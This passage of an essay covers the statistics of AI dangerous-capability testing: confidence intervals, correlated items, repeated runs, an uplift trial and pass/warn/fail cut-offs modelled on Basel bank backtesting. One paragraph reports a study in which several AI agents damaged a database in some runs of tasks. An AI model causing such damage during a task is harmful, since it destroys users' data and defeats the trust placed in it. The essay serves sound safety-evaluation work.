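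Experts can mark every answer on a 60-item test themselves, which is probably less work than calibrating an automatic grader for each new model.

### Intervals for a small test

Suppose the evaluators have dealt with bias as well as they can, and the model solves 20 of 60 independent items. They would usually express the remaining random error as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals should contain the true success rate.

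The textbook formula relies on the normal approximation, which treats scores as if they followed a bell curve. With *q* as the observed share of successes and *n* as the number of items, it gives

$$q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For 20 successes out of 60, the formula gives an interval of 21% to 45%, which is reasonable. But for 0 out of 60 it gives 0% to 0%, which would mean that 60 failures prove the model can never succeed. For Anthropic's test in which Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one target out of ten, the interval would be −9% to 29%. The formula estimates the spread from the observed score, and that estimate is far too small when the score is near 0 or 1. This is a problem because low scores are the ones that lead to a pass.

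In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 items, with true success rates they had chosen. Even at 100 items, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the bell curve for large samples, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the observed items, another popular method, also did badly.

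The Wilson interval fixes most of the problem by computing the spread from each candidate true rate instead of the observed one. It keeps every rate *p* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard deviations of what *p* predicts. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are

$$\frac{q + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the true rate at which the observed score or a lower one would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the true rate at which the observed score or a higher one would have a 2.5% chance.

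A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluators believed before the test. If they treat every true rate as equally likely, their belief after *k* successes in *n* items follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. The interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
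| 20 of 60 | 21% to 45% | 23% to 46% | 22% to 47% | 23% to 46% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 41% |
| 0 of 60 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 6.0% | 0.04% to 5.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider the exact interval too wide, meaning that it contains the true rate more often than its stated confidence level implies. That is a fairly mild fault when testing for a dangerous capability, and evaluators who need guaranteed coverage may prefer the exact interval. The choice among these intervals matters much less than avoiding the normal approximation.

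The Bayesian calculation also gives the probability that the true rate is above a given threshold, which is what decision-makers tend to ask about. With a score of 20 out of 60, the probability that the true rate is 50% or more is about 0.5%, and the probability that it exceeds 30% is about 73%. These figures depend on the prior, so evaluators who already had reason to suspect danger would get higher probabilities.

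A score of 20 therefore rules out the danger level fairly well, but it is weak evidence about whether the model is below the warning level. The Wilson interval lies entirely below 30% only if the score is 11 or less.

### What zero successes prove

A model with true success rate *p* fails all *n* items with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the true rate *p* is 4.9%, the chance of scoring 0 of 60 is 5%. After 0 of 60, evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 4.9%. This bound is lower than the 6.0% in the table because it is one-sided. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same bound, 5%.

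That is conclusive if the danger level is 50%, but for some capabilities a much lower rate would be dangerous. At a rate of 4.9%, an attacker who can try many targets and needs only one success has an even chance of getting it within 14 attempts.

Kaur applied the same formula to safety tests that look for harmful outputs. Kaur calls a clean result a "false certification" if the model produces harmful outputs at a given rate. The table shows the probability of a false certification, with a column added for 60 prompts.

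| True rate of harmful outputs | 60 prompts | 250 | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The 520 prompts correspond to AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the 2,100 to the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed. To keep the chance of false certification below 5%, evaluators need 299 prompts if the rate is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Seven of the eight suites are large enough for the 1% rate, but none is large enough for 0.1%.

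Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. Zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts still shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. But it does little to distinguish between rates lower than that. For example, it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77, because a run with no harmful outputs is likely at either rate.

### Related items

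All these calculations assume that the items are independent, but writing 60 separate tasks is expensive, so evaluators may write 15 and make four variants of each. The four variants depend on the same key fact, so a model tends to either solve them all or fail them all.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. If each family has *m* items and the correlation between results in the same family is *ρ*, the number of items shrinks to an effective number of

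$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 60 items come in families of four with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of items is 60 divided by 1.9, or about 32. The Wilson interval for a score of 20 out of 60 then widens from 23–46% to 20–51%, which includes the danger level. A model at the danger level would score 20 or lower about 4% of the time, instead of 0.7%, and the score alone doesn't reveal this higher risk.

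The size of the correlation depends on the test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examined a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants with different names and numbers. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success. Across repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score 51% of the time.

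Software tasks from the same code repository were much less alike, with a typical correlation of about 0.03. For 15 families of four, correlations of 0.03 and 0.74 would leave 60 items worth about 55 or 19 independent ones. (The 19 is somewhat pessimistic, because Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each mathematics problem and single attempts correlate less.)

Evaluators can estimate the correlation before they test a new model. On the software tasks, Qiu used the results of 10 earlier systems to predict how much drawing the tasks from only a few repositories would widen the spread of scores for 119 others. The prediction was within 3% for a typical system as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories, although individual systems varied more. A developer that keeps item-by-item results for its past models could do the same.

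The effective number is only an approximation. Kaur advises against using it to calculate the exact interval, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of this kind gave reliable intervals for small tests with related items.

Adaptive testing is an extreme case of dependence. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's way of counting. A second trial would have to start from scratch.

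### What repeated runs add

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve an item on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Evaluators often respond by running every item several times. With *n* independent items and *R* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{R}\right)$$

*B* is the variance across items in the model's chance of solving them, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same item. Extra runs reduce *W*/*R* but not *B*, which comes from the choice of items.

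*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts on 99 recent programming problems, with 16 models and five runs per prompt. About 80% of the time, a model solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The runs used a fairly low randomness setting, and repetition would help more with a higher setting or more problems of middling difficulty.

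Counting repeated runs of the same item as separate items makes a score look more precise than it is. If a model is run five times on each of 60 items and succeeds in 100 of the 300 runs, treating the runs as independent gives an interval of 28% to 39%. With the typical correlation between runs that Zhou and colleagues found, 0.74, the 300 runs give about as much information as 75 independent items. The interval is then 24% to 45%, only slightly narrower than a single run of each item would give.

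*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models are compared on the same items, the variation between runs usually exceeds the variation from the choice of items. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the difficulty cancels out. Averaging over runs then helps a lot. On a set of 164 programming problems, comparing item by item and averaging over runs reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs are therefore a good way to find out whether a new version is better than the old one, but they do little to show how far either is from the danger level.

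Running each item several times also shows what an attacker could do by retrying. A model that always solves the same third of the items and a model that solves every item a third of the time will both score about 20 out of 60 if each item is run once. Given five attempts at each item, the first still solves a third of them, while the second solves 87%. The second model is far more dangerous if attackers can retry and can tell when they have succeeded.

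Khurdi's study of August 2026 shows that a single run can miss damage that a model causes in other runs of the same task. It covers nine models and 20 tasks, with 8 to 32 runs of most combinations. No model damaged the database in every run of a task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage in the development phase, a single run was clean 80% of the time on average. For three models held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, but it rests on five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight Khurdi had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, it takes about 18 runs to reduce the chance of seeing no damage to below 5%.

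These percentages don't describe agents in general, since Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would sometimes occur. The study also measures harmful behaviour, not ability. But the same arithmetic applies to capabilities, so an item that a model solves in one run out of six will usually appear as a failure.

### A trial that could not settle the question

Uplift trials face the same limits, and their data is far more expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five tasks that resemble the steps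 of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models may have cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by about 2.6, or had any effect in between. For the difference between the rates, an interval built from the Wilson limits runs from about 10 percentage points lower in the AI group to 7 points higher.

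Other results suggested that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

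The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 95% probability would take about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as this trial had.

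It would be wrong to report this as evidence that the models gave no help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends planning uplift trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If the result is still not significant, the researchers should run an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect of that size. This trial's data don't rule out a doubling, but they count against a very large effect, at least for novices using mid-2025 models, which are now well behind the best.

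### How many items it takes to tell 30% from 50%

Evaluators can avoid this problem by working out the size of the test beforehand. Suppose they use a single cut-off and want to limit both the chance of a missed danger at the danger level *d* and the chance of a false alarm at the warning level *w*. The cut-off has to be far enough below *d* to catch most dangerous models and far enough above *w* to spare most harmless ones. Both are possible once the gap between the levels is as large as the two margins together, which happens when

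$$n = \left(\frac{z_m\sqrt{d(1-d)} + z_f\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{d-w}\right)^2$$

Here *z* is 1.645 for an error rate of 5% and 2.326 for 1%, with *m* marking missed dangers and *f* false alarms.

For levels of 30% and 50%, error rates of 5% require 63 items, so the running example's 60 are just about enough. Error rates of 1% require 125. If the evaluators accept 5% false alarms but only 1% missed dangers, because a missed danger costs more, they need 92. The formula uses the normal approximation, which is tolerable in the middle of the scale, but they should check the answer against the binomial distribution, which typically adds a few items. (A test that can stop early may need fewer on average.)

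The gap between the levels has the largest effect on the number of items needed, and halving it roughly quadruples that number. The gap depends on how often the developer tests. The table uses the warning levels calculated earlier for full elicitation, with 30% for the three-month interval.

| Months between tests | Warning level | Items for 5% errors | Items for 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 547 | 1,094 |
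| 3 | 30% | 63 | 125 |
| 6 | 14% | 15 | 30 |

A developer that switches from quarterly to monthly testing can narrow its safety buffer, but it needs almost nine times as many test items to use the narrower buffer. If it can't write that many, it should still test monthly but keep the wider buffer.

Even a much larger test can't reliably classify a model right at the cut-off. Borderline results aren't rare in factories. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* found that many of 880 measured dimensions were close to the approval line.

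Related items multiply all of these numbers by the design effect. If items come in families of four with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the test needs 120 items instead of 63, or 30 families instead of 15.

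## Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

For a test of a given size, someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger. Evaluators can use decision theory to turn that judgement into cut-offs. They assign a number to the harm from each kind of mistake, work out the probability of danger at each score, and choose the verdict with the lowest expected harm at that score.

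### The rule with two verdicts

Let *π* be the probability that the model is dangerous, given its score and whatever the evaluators knew beforehand. A pass costs nothing if the model is harmless and *C*<sub>missed</sub> if it is dangerous, so its expected cost is *π C*<sub>missed</sub>. A fail costs *C*<sub>false</sub> if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *π*) *C*<sub>false</sub>. The fail is cheaper when

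$$\pi > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

The probability of danger above which evaluators should fail a model depends only on the ratio of the harm from a missed danger to the harm from a false alarm. If evaluators rate these harms at 100 and 5, the threshold is 5/(100 + 5), or about 4.8%. They should fail a model above that threshold even if it is probably harmless.

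The formula is standard in other fields. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to allocating donor kidneys, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to alerts about possible computer intrusions. Manufacturers often leave a safety margin on one side of an approval line, and *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* describes such margins as rough approximations of the formula.

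Doctors also use it in reverse, to find out how a person weighs the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A company board that can't say how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm may still be able to say at what probability of danger it would hold back a release. If the answer is 5%, the board considers a missed danger 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

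### Adding a warn

Suppose a warn costs *C*<sub>warn</sub> whether or not the model is dangerous. This covers the extra testing and the delay, and it assumes that the extra testing settles the matter before the developer does anything unsafe. A pass is cheaper than a warn when *π C*<sub>missed</sub> is less than *C*<sub>warn</sub>, and a fail is cheaper than a warn when (1 − *π*) *C*<sub>false</sub> is less than *C*<sub>warn</sub>. The evaluators should therefore

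$$\text{pass if } \pi < \frac{C_{\text{warn}}}{C_{\text{missed}}}, \qquad \text{fail if } \pi > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{warn}}}{C_{\text{false}}}$$

and warn in between. There is something in between only if the pass boundary is below the fail boundary, which means

$$C_{\text{warn}} < \frac{C_{\text{missed}}\, C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{missed}} + C_{\text{false}}}$$

If the loss is 100 for a missed danger, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a warn, the evaluators pass a model when the probability that it is dangerous is below 1%, fail it when the probability is above 80%, and warn otherwise. A warn would stop being worthwhile if its loss rose to 500/105, or about 4.8. This is just under the loss for a false alarm because a missed danger is so much worse that evaluators who couldn't warn would nearly always fail the model instead.

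The idea comes from Chow, who worked out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input, which engineers call the reject option. Hu notes in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) that Chow weighted both kinds of error equally, and credits Pietraszek's later work for the condition under which the middle zone exists when the weights differ.

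A middle zone, where cases are sent for a further test, is not always worthwhile. In *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, Tortorella (2000) tried seven sets of error costs on a diabetes test, keeping the cost of a further test the same, and found a middle zone in only three. When a missed case cost 50 and a false alarm cost 25, the further test was never worth its cost. When both error costs were eight times as high, the rule sent 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones for the further test.

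### Working through the 60-item test

Suppose the model's true success rate is either 30% or 50%, and the evaluators put the chance of 50% at one in ten before the test. This starting probability is the prior. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, and a score of *k* changes them to

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.3}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{0.5}{0.7}\right)^{60-k}$$

The two brackets together form the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a dangerous model is to get the score than a harmless one. The table gives the result at 24 and at the scores where the verdict changes.

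| Score | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger | Cost of pass | Cost of warn | Cost of fail | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.039 | 0.43% | 0.43 | 1 | 4.98 | Pass |
| 21 | 0.091 | 1.003% | 1.003 | 1 | 4.95 | Warn |
| 24 | 1.16 | 11.4% | 11.4 | 1 | 4.43 | Warn |
| 28 | 34.3 | 79.2% | 79.2 | 1 | 1.04 | Warn |
| 29 | 80.1 | 89.9% | 89.9 | 1 | 0.51 | Fail |

The model passes with a score of 0 to 20, gets a warn from 21 to 28 and fails at 29 or more. A score of 21 narrowly misses a pass. A pass requires a score that reduces the odds of danger from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, and 21 reduces them by a factor of 10.97.

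With these zones, a dangerous model passes 0.7% of the time, a harmless one fails 0.2% of the time, and the average loss per test is 0.32. With only pass and fail verdicts, the best rule would be to fail models scoring 23 or more, which gives an average loss of 0.73. Adding the warn verdict therefore cuts the average loss by more than half, but 24% of harmless models and 34% of dangerous ones receive that verdict.

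Real models can have other success rates. A model with a 40% success rate would get a warn 70% of the time, a pass 18% and a fail 12%. A fuller calculation would spread the prior over all possible rates and let the harm from a pass increase with the rate, but the method is the same.

### What makes the warn zone wide or narrow

Each extra success multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3, because the odds of solving an item are 1 to 1 for the dangerous model and 3 to 7 for the harmless one. Raising the probability of danger from 1% to 80% multiplies the odds by 396, which takes about seven extra successes, however many items the test has. On a 600-item test with the same solve rates and the same weighting of missed dangers against false alarms, the warn zone would still span about seven successes, but that would be just over 1% of the scale instead of 12%.

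The warn zone widens as the two levels get closer together. With the warning level at 43%, as for a developer that tests monthly, each success provides so little evidence that the zone would span about 21 successes. Related items also widen the zone. If they come in families of four with a correlation of 0.3, the evidence from the whole test shrinks by a factor of roughly 1.9, and the pass, warn and fail zones become about 0 to 18, 19 to 31, and 32 or more successes.

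The warn zone narrows as the loss assigned to a warn increases. It runs from 22 to 26 when the loss is 2, and contains only 23 and 24 when the loss is 4.

The warn zone also depends on how reliably the follow-up catches dangerous models. Suppose it misses 2% of those it examines. The average loss from giving a dangerous model a warn then rises from 1 to 3, and the warn zone shrinks to 22 to 26. The highest passing score becomes 21 because a warn is slightly less useful, but most of the change is at the top, where models scoring 27 or 28 now fail.

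Some models deserve a warn because their pattern of answers is unfamiliar, which the calculation doesn't account for. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous inputs, which fall where the two classes overlap, from novel ones, which resemble nothing seen before. A score of 24 is ambiguous, while a model that solves only the 15 hardest items is novel. Its score of 15 would earn a pass, but the evaluators shouldn't trust that result.

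### The prior and how much it matters

If the evaluators start from a 30% chance of danger instead of 10%, the prior odds are 3 to 7. A score of 20 now leaves a 1.6% probability of danger, which is too high for a pass, and a score of 27 leaves an 86% probability, which is enough for a fail. The zones become 0 to 19 for a pass, 20 to 26 for a warning, and 27 or more for a fail. Tripling the prior has the same effect as 1.6 extra successes, so both boundaries move down by about that much.

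*Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), which discusses draft rules from the US drug regulator, argues that a prior can be treated as information from before the study, in reply to critics who call it just an opinion. Researchers who use conventional methods also rely on such information when they choose a sample size. For a dangerous capability, evaluators could base the prior on the previous version's score, the typical gain between versions, and results on related tests.

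This answers the objection only if the information is good. A developer convinced that its model is harmless might choose a prior of 0.1%. The rule would then pass every score up to 26, and a model at the danger level would pass 18% of the time. The rule would even pass the model untested, because 0.1% is already below the 1% boundary. The choice of prior can therefore decide the result in advance, so nobody who gains from a pass should make it.

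Kaur uses the same rule to work out how much evidence a clean safety test must provide. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the prior odds are even, the test has to reduce the odds of danger by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harmful-output rate of 1% from one of 0.5% then takes 915 prompts with no harmful outputs. For rates ten times lower it takes 9,204, and for rates a hundred times lower it takes 92,097. In a template for reporting such tests, Kaur asks evaluators to state both how much worse an unsafe release is than an unnecessary delay and the prior odds, so that readers can substitute their own values.

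### If nobody knows the costs

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows how much harm a missed danger would do. A model might help a criminal steal some money or help a terrorist start an epidemic. The numbers 100, 5 and 1 were chosen only for convenience, and evaluators could start from the cut-offs they wanted and pick numbers to match.

It helps that the loss from a missed danger affects only the pass boundary, and that a tenfold increase in this loss lowers the boundary by fewer than three successes. The fail boundary depends on the loss from a warn relative to the loss from a false alarm. Both consist largely of delay and extra work, which a developer can estimate.

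Evaluators can therefore report the zones for a range of assumptions. The kidney study fixed a list of seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows results across many thresholds, because any single one would hide how much the results depend on the costs. It also specifies the relevant range beforehand, from a 5% threshold, which treats a missed cancer as equivalent to 19 unnecessary referrals, to a 30% threshold, which treats it as equivalent to 2.3. The next table gives the zones for the 60-item test under a range of assumptions, with the cost of a false alarm still set at 5 and that of a warn at 1.

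| Prior chance of danger | Highest pass if a missed danger costs 20 | Highest pass if it costs 100 | Highest pass if it costs 1,000 | Lowest fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 23 | 21 | 31 |
| 10% | 22 | 20 | 18 | 29 |
| 30% | 21 | 19 | 16 | 27 |
| 50% | 20 | 18 | 15 | 26 |

Suppose the people involved disagree, but all put the prior between 10% and 30% and the harm of a missed danger between 100 and 1,000. They still agree that a score of 16 or less is a pass, 21 to 26 is a warn, and 29 or more is a fail. They only have to settle how to classify scores of 17 to 20 and 27 to 28, and they can do that before the test.

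### Fixing the missed-danger rate first

Evaluators can also avoid putting a number on the harm of each error by choosing the highest chance of a missed danger they will accept, then keeping false alarms as low as that limit allows. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, notes that it is common in disease screening, where some harms, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) adds that practitioners find it easier to choose and interpret a limit on an error rate than a number for an error's harm. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, also reasoned from error rates when it set its zones.

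With only two verdicts, the running example gives these results:

| Highest accepted chance of a missed danger | Highest passing score | False alarms at the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 | 6% |
| 1% | 20 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 17 | 55% |

With three verdicts, the first section's cut-offs of 20 and 27 hold both errors to about 1%.

This kind of limit doesn't depend on a prior probability that the model is dangerous, so a developer can't weaken it by assuming that danger is unlikely. It also covers every model above the danger level, since a more capable model is even less likely to score 20 or below.

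With two verdicts and a 10% prior, a pass mark of 20 makes sense only if a missed danger is between 99 and 230 times as bad as a false alarm. With a 30% prior, the range is 26 to 60. Evaluators who choose a 1% limit because it is a round number still accept some ratio of this kind, so they should calculate it and decide whether they agree with it.

The limit must also hold for new models, not just for the data used to set it. Huang simulated medical tests tuned to catch 95% of cases in existing data and found that they caught fewer than 95% of new cases on average. Evaluators who choose a cut-off by looking at a few models already known to be dangerous should expect the same problem. They can tighten the cut-off until it meets the limit on average or, more strictly, until it does so with high probability. With the same families of four related items, the pass mark must also drop from 20 to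 about 17 to keep missed dangers below 1%.

It is probably best to set the pass boundary with a limit on missed dangers and the fail boundary with costs. The limit protects against a convenient prior or an underestimate of the harm from a catastrophe, while the fail boundary depends on costs that a developer can estimate.

For similar reasons, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that uplift trials have at least a 95% chance of detecting a real effect. Behavioural scientists often plan for only 80%, which they call 80% power, and allow a 5% chance of a false positive, so they accept a risk of a miss four times as high as the risk of a false alarm. The proposal keeps the 5% but raises the power, because overlooking a model that helps an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. It also recommends reporting results both with and without the usual corrections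 for testing many hypotheses, since strict corrections can hide a real risk.

Going from 80% to 95% power takes about two thirds more participants. Many past studies were far too small to reach either level. Of the nine evaluations the proposal lists, four gave no sample size and three had at most ten people or teams per condition.

The proposal's 5% error rates for both misses and false alarms treat the two mistakes as equally serious. If a miss is worse, researchers should accept more than 5% false alarms. The proposal's example of the smallest effect worth detecting, a fivefold uplift, is also too high. It is about twice the uplift at which Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous capability in Claude Opus 4.

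### Who bears the costs

The costs in the formula include those to everyone affected, but the people who choose the cut-offs bear only some of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders bear much of the risk from AI systems they have little ability to scrutinise. The developer, however, pays for delays and extra tests itself.

Suppose the developer bears only 10 of the 100 units of loss from a missed danger, but all of the loss from a false alarm or a warn result. Even an honest developer would then have reason to pass models with up to a 10% chance of being dangerous, instead of 1%. With a 10% prior probability of danger, the highest passing score would rise from 20 to 23, and a model at the danger level would pass 4.6% of the time instead of 0.7%.

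A regulator may have the opposite incentive. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece on US drug approval, argues that the regulator is blamed for approving a bad drug because some victims are identifiable, whereas nobody can name the people who died waiting for a good one. If an AI regulator bore only 0.5 of the loss of 5 from a false alarm, but still bore the loss of 1 from a warn, it would have no reason to use warns. It would fail every model scoring 21 or more, including 24% of those at the warning level.

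The right balance also depends on the harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used data on the burden of each disease to calculate what risk of approving an ineffective drug would minimise total harm. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, it was 27.9%, against the standard limit of 2.5%. For prostate cancer, the standard limit was too lax. A developer that uses the same error rates for help with phishing emails and help with biological weapons is probably too strict about one and too lax about the other.

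Medical researchers can ask patients how much uncertainty they will accept in return for earlier access to a device, and *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* describes trials whose statistical thresholds reflect those preferences. Asking the people affected is harder for AI, because the possible victims of an attack include people who never use the model and gain little from its release. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Until regulators do so, a developer can at least publish the weights it gave to missed dangers and false alarms and let outsiders challenge them.

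### What a false alarm costs beyond delay

A false alarm delays the model's benefits and takes specialists away from models that may really be dangerous. It can also lead to unnecessary safeguards that block legitimate work, such as vaccine research.

A false alarm can also make people less willing to believe the next alarm. Suppose 10% of tested models are dangerous and evaluators use the best single cut-off, 23. Then 49% of fails are false alarms. If only 1% of models are dangerous, the best cut-off rises to 26, but 69% of fails are false alarms. Managers who see that most fails are false alarms may start to override them.

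The evaluators can include this effect in the weight they give a false alarm. If one false alarm makes the developer two percentage points more likely to override a later correct fail verdict, the weight rises by 2% of 100, from 5 to 7. The best single cut-off then moves from 23 to 24. With three verdicts, the fail boundary stays at 29.

Adding a warn verdict between pass and fail makes a fail much more credible. If scores of 0 to 20 pass, 21 to 28 warn, and 29 or more fail, and the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10%, only 3% of fails are false alarms. However, 86% of warns go to harmless models. A developer that expects a warn to mean danger will soon learn to ignore it, so evaluators should say from the start that most warns will end in a pass after further testing.

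## How bank supervisors cut a count into three zones

Bank supervisors faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they began to let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital to hold. Accepting a bad model would leave a bank short of capital, and rejecting a good one would penalise the bank needlessly. The supervisors had to judge each model from a small, noisy count. They set their zones based on error rates and published their reasoning.

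### Value-at-risk and the backtest

A bank's value-at-risk is the loss it expects to exceed on only a stated share of days, usually 1%. If its daily value-at-risk is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100.

The estimate determines how much capital the bank needs. Under the rules in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank had to hold the higher of the previous day's value-at-risk and three times the average over the past 60 business days. For this purpose, it calculated value-at-risk for price moves over ten trading days. A bank with an average value-at-risk of $30 million would normally need $90 million in capital.

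Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high. The Committee kept it because models have weaknesses that nobody can measure one by one. Large price moves happen more often than the bell curve implies ("fat tails"), volatility can change abruptly, and the estimates usually ignore trading during the day.

A multiplier that is the same for everyone gives a bank no reason to improve its model, so the Committee added a backtest, which compares a bank's past risk estimates with its actual results. An exception is a day on which the loss exceeded the estimate. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the past 12 months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over that period.

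The backtest uses one-day estimates because a bank's positions change so much in ten days that comparing results with a ten-day estimate would mean little. Even within a day, trading and fees can distort the result. In its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the Basel Committee therefore urged banks to run the comparison twice, once with their actual profits and losses and once with those they would have made if they had kept their positions unchanged overnight.

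### Why the Committee rejected a single threshold

If exceptions on different days are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, like the score on the 60-item test, with 250 days in place of 60 items and a 1% chance of an exception in place of the true success rate.

An inaccurate model might cover only 97% of days instead of 99%, so that losses exceed its estimate on 3% of them. If losses follow a bell curve, the bank's estimate is then about a fifth too low, because the 97% point is 1.88 standard deviations from the average and the 99% point is 2.33.

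No single threshold reliably separates accurate models from those with 97% coverage. If supervisors reject every model with five or more exceptions, they wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 12.8% of those with 97% coverage. If they reject only models with seven or more, they reject 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of those with 97% coverage. The Basel Committee gave this trade-off as its reason for using three zones.

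Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, which raises no concern by itself. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the result could come from an accurate or an inaccurate model. Ten or more put it in the red zone, which almost certainly indicates a problem. As the count rises, so does the multiplier:

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has this many or fewer |
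|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.22% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 95.88% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 98.63% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 99.60% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 99.89% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 99.97% |
| 10 | Red | 4.00 | 99.99% |

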